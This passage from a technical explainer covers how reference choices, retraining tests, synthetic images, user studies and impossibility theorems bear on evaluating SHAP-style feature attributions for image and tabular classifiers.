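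The sampling adds another uncertainty. Each digit image has 784 pixels (28 by 28). If Kernel SHAP treated every pixel as a player, 615,440 coalitions would keep or omit only one or two pixels, over twelve times the 50,000 samples it used. Lundberg and Lee had also adapted LIME to use single pixels. Because the test used only 20 images, the result is best read as an early demonstration that maps can find the strokes separating two digits.

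### Retraining and synthetic images

One way to deal with unfamiliar test images is to train a network on images altered in the same way. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues study tests of this kind in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. In the basic version, researchers delete the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network, and measure how much accuracy falls.

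The retrained network has learned from filled images, but it is not the network that the map explained. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by their snouts and a correct map ranks the snout first. A network retrained without the snouts may learn to use the ears and do just as well, so the correct map gets a bad score. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map always selects the whole digit, the holes are shaped like the digits, and the retrained network can learn to classify the images by the holes.

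The amount of computation required also limits the approach. Comparing five references at four levels of deletion with three random seeds takes 60 training runs. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* lists heavy computation and conflicting rankings among the problems of existing tests. Izzo and colleagues' retraining experiments, described earlier, had already found that one reference did best on synthetic data and another on credit-card data.

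Parts can be removed more cleanly from synthetic images. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a set of artificial birds built from separate parts. A program can draw the same bird without its beak, leaving no black patch or hard edge, and researchers can compare the change in the classifier's output with the beak's attribution.

Even removing a part cleanly measures its effect against only one of several possible references. The beak could score differently against a bird with no beak than against a bird with another species' beak. Knowing which parts distinguish the classes is also not enough to judge the scores, because a network may have learned to use only some of those parts. And because the network was trained on artificial birds, the best reference for it may not suit a classifier of photographs.

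### Evidence from tabular data

*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest direct comparison of references using SHAP methods, but it uses tabular data rather than images. Its five data sets cover body movements, card fraud, crime in communities, spam and reoffending. Haug and colleagues applied Deep SHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients to a network with one hidden layer, and Kernel SHAP to a support vector machine. They then replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and recorded the fall in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

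No reference was best in every case. On average, constant values, blurred inputs, Gaussian noise around the input and expected values from the training data all did well. Uniform noise and the most distant data point often did no better than a random baseline. In the ImageNet results of Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, however, uniform noise was among the better references. So a reference that works for photographs may fail for tabular data, and vice versa.

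Haug and colleagues suggest that references work better when they follow the distribution of the data, but they leave a proper test of this to later work. The way they prepared the data may also have favored some references. They shifted every continuous feature to have a mean of zero, so an all-zero reference was also the average input. With raw pixel intensities, an all-zero reference is a black image and would not have this advantage.

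A test that removes features also can't tell whether people understand the result. The audit in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, from April 2026, compared eight kinds of Shapley value on five tabular data sets. Its 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews. Some of the main results were:

| Way of filling missing features | Deletion score (lower is better) | Clarity, odds ratio | Confidence, odds ratio |
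|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.11 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean | 0.19 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Background rows | 0.16 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 1.23 | 1.58 |

An odds ratio above 1 means higher clarity than the average participant rating, or higher confidence than in cases that had no explanation. The zeros reference had the best deletion score but the lowest clarity rating of the eight references. Its low clarity rating was statistically significant, but its lead in deletion was uncertain because the scores varied by about 0.1 between resamples.

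None of the eight reliably made people's decisions more accurate, although several made people more confident. The audit's abstract says that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence", which is a little strong, because the odds ratio for uniform random fills was only 1.02. It is more serious that confidence could rise a lot with no gain in accuracy.

The audit warns that these results may not carry over to heatmaps. Sampling each feature separately gave the clearest explanations for tables, but sampling pixels this way would fill the gaps in a photograph with noise. People can also prefer a heatmap for reasons unrelated to the classifier. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021), users gave a modified occlusion method significantly higher ratings for satisfaction, trust and understanding. Such ratings are useful for designing an explanation,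 but a convincing heatmap could get high ratings even if it highlighted the wrong pixels.

### What no reference can guarantee

We cannot answer some questions with these attributions, whichever reference we choose. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether attributions show how the output changes when one feature changes slightly. They considered methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions have local accuracy. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function.

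Exact Shapley values with a background set have both properties, but Deep SHAP can lack the second. Suppose a network computes x₁ + x₂ by adding the smaller value to the larger. It computes the smaller through a ReLU, as before, and the larger with a built-in maximum. For the image (2, 1) and a black reference, Max SHAP divides the maximum into 1½ and ½, and the Rescale rule divides the minimum into 0 and 1. Each pixel gets 1½ in total, whereas the separate functions x₁ and x₂ would give 2 and 1.

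The theorem has two further conditions. The background must include values of the feature outside the small range in question, as a black reference does for a grey pixel. And the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can do. Under these conditions, for any rule that uses only the attributions to decide between two possible behaviours,

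$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of recognising the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of recognising the first when it is present. A coin flip gives ½ for both, which already reaches this limit.

A one-pixel image shows why. Let the pixel's intensity be 1 and the reference black, so that its attribution is f(1) − f(0). One classifier computes f(x) = x. Another's output rises from 0 at black to 1½ at intensity ½, then falls by 1 per unit of intensity. Both output 1 for the image and 0 for the reference, so both give the pixel an attribution of 1. But brightening the pixel slightly raises the first output and lowers the second. Attributions can also differ when the responses to brightening are the same. A third classifier that matches the first above intensity ½ but outputs 5 for black gives the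 pixel an attribution of −4. Deep SHAP gives the same three attributions because it must assign the whole output difference to the only pixel.

This worst-case result doesn't show that attributions from trained networks are usually uninformative, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. For each of three image collections (MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10), they trained ten convolutional networks and sampled ten pixels in each of 20 test images. They changed each pixel by up to 10% of its range and checked whether its attribution predicted the direction of the output's response, or predicted an unusually large response. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing.

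The image results are weaker evidence against SHAP than they first appear. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed gradient method also performed close to chance, although the theorem does not cover them. Bilodeau and colleagues computed the SHAP scores by blocking out groups of pixels, so a single pixel's score may have been its share of the score for a whole block. On tabular data, however, the simpler local methods sometimes did much better than SHAP.

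SHAP's defenders can fairly reply that an attribution divides the difference in output between an image and its reference, and isn't meant to predict the effect of small changes. But people often read attribution maps as if they did predict this, for example when they take a low score on a hospital's watermark to mean that an X-ray classifier ignores it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing that by changing the watermark and running the classifier again. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output with over 90% sensitivity, if the pixels change by at most 5% and the output cannot vary too steeply. To test only one specific change, such as replacing the watermark with the plain background around it, one extra run is enough for that image.
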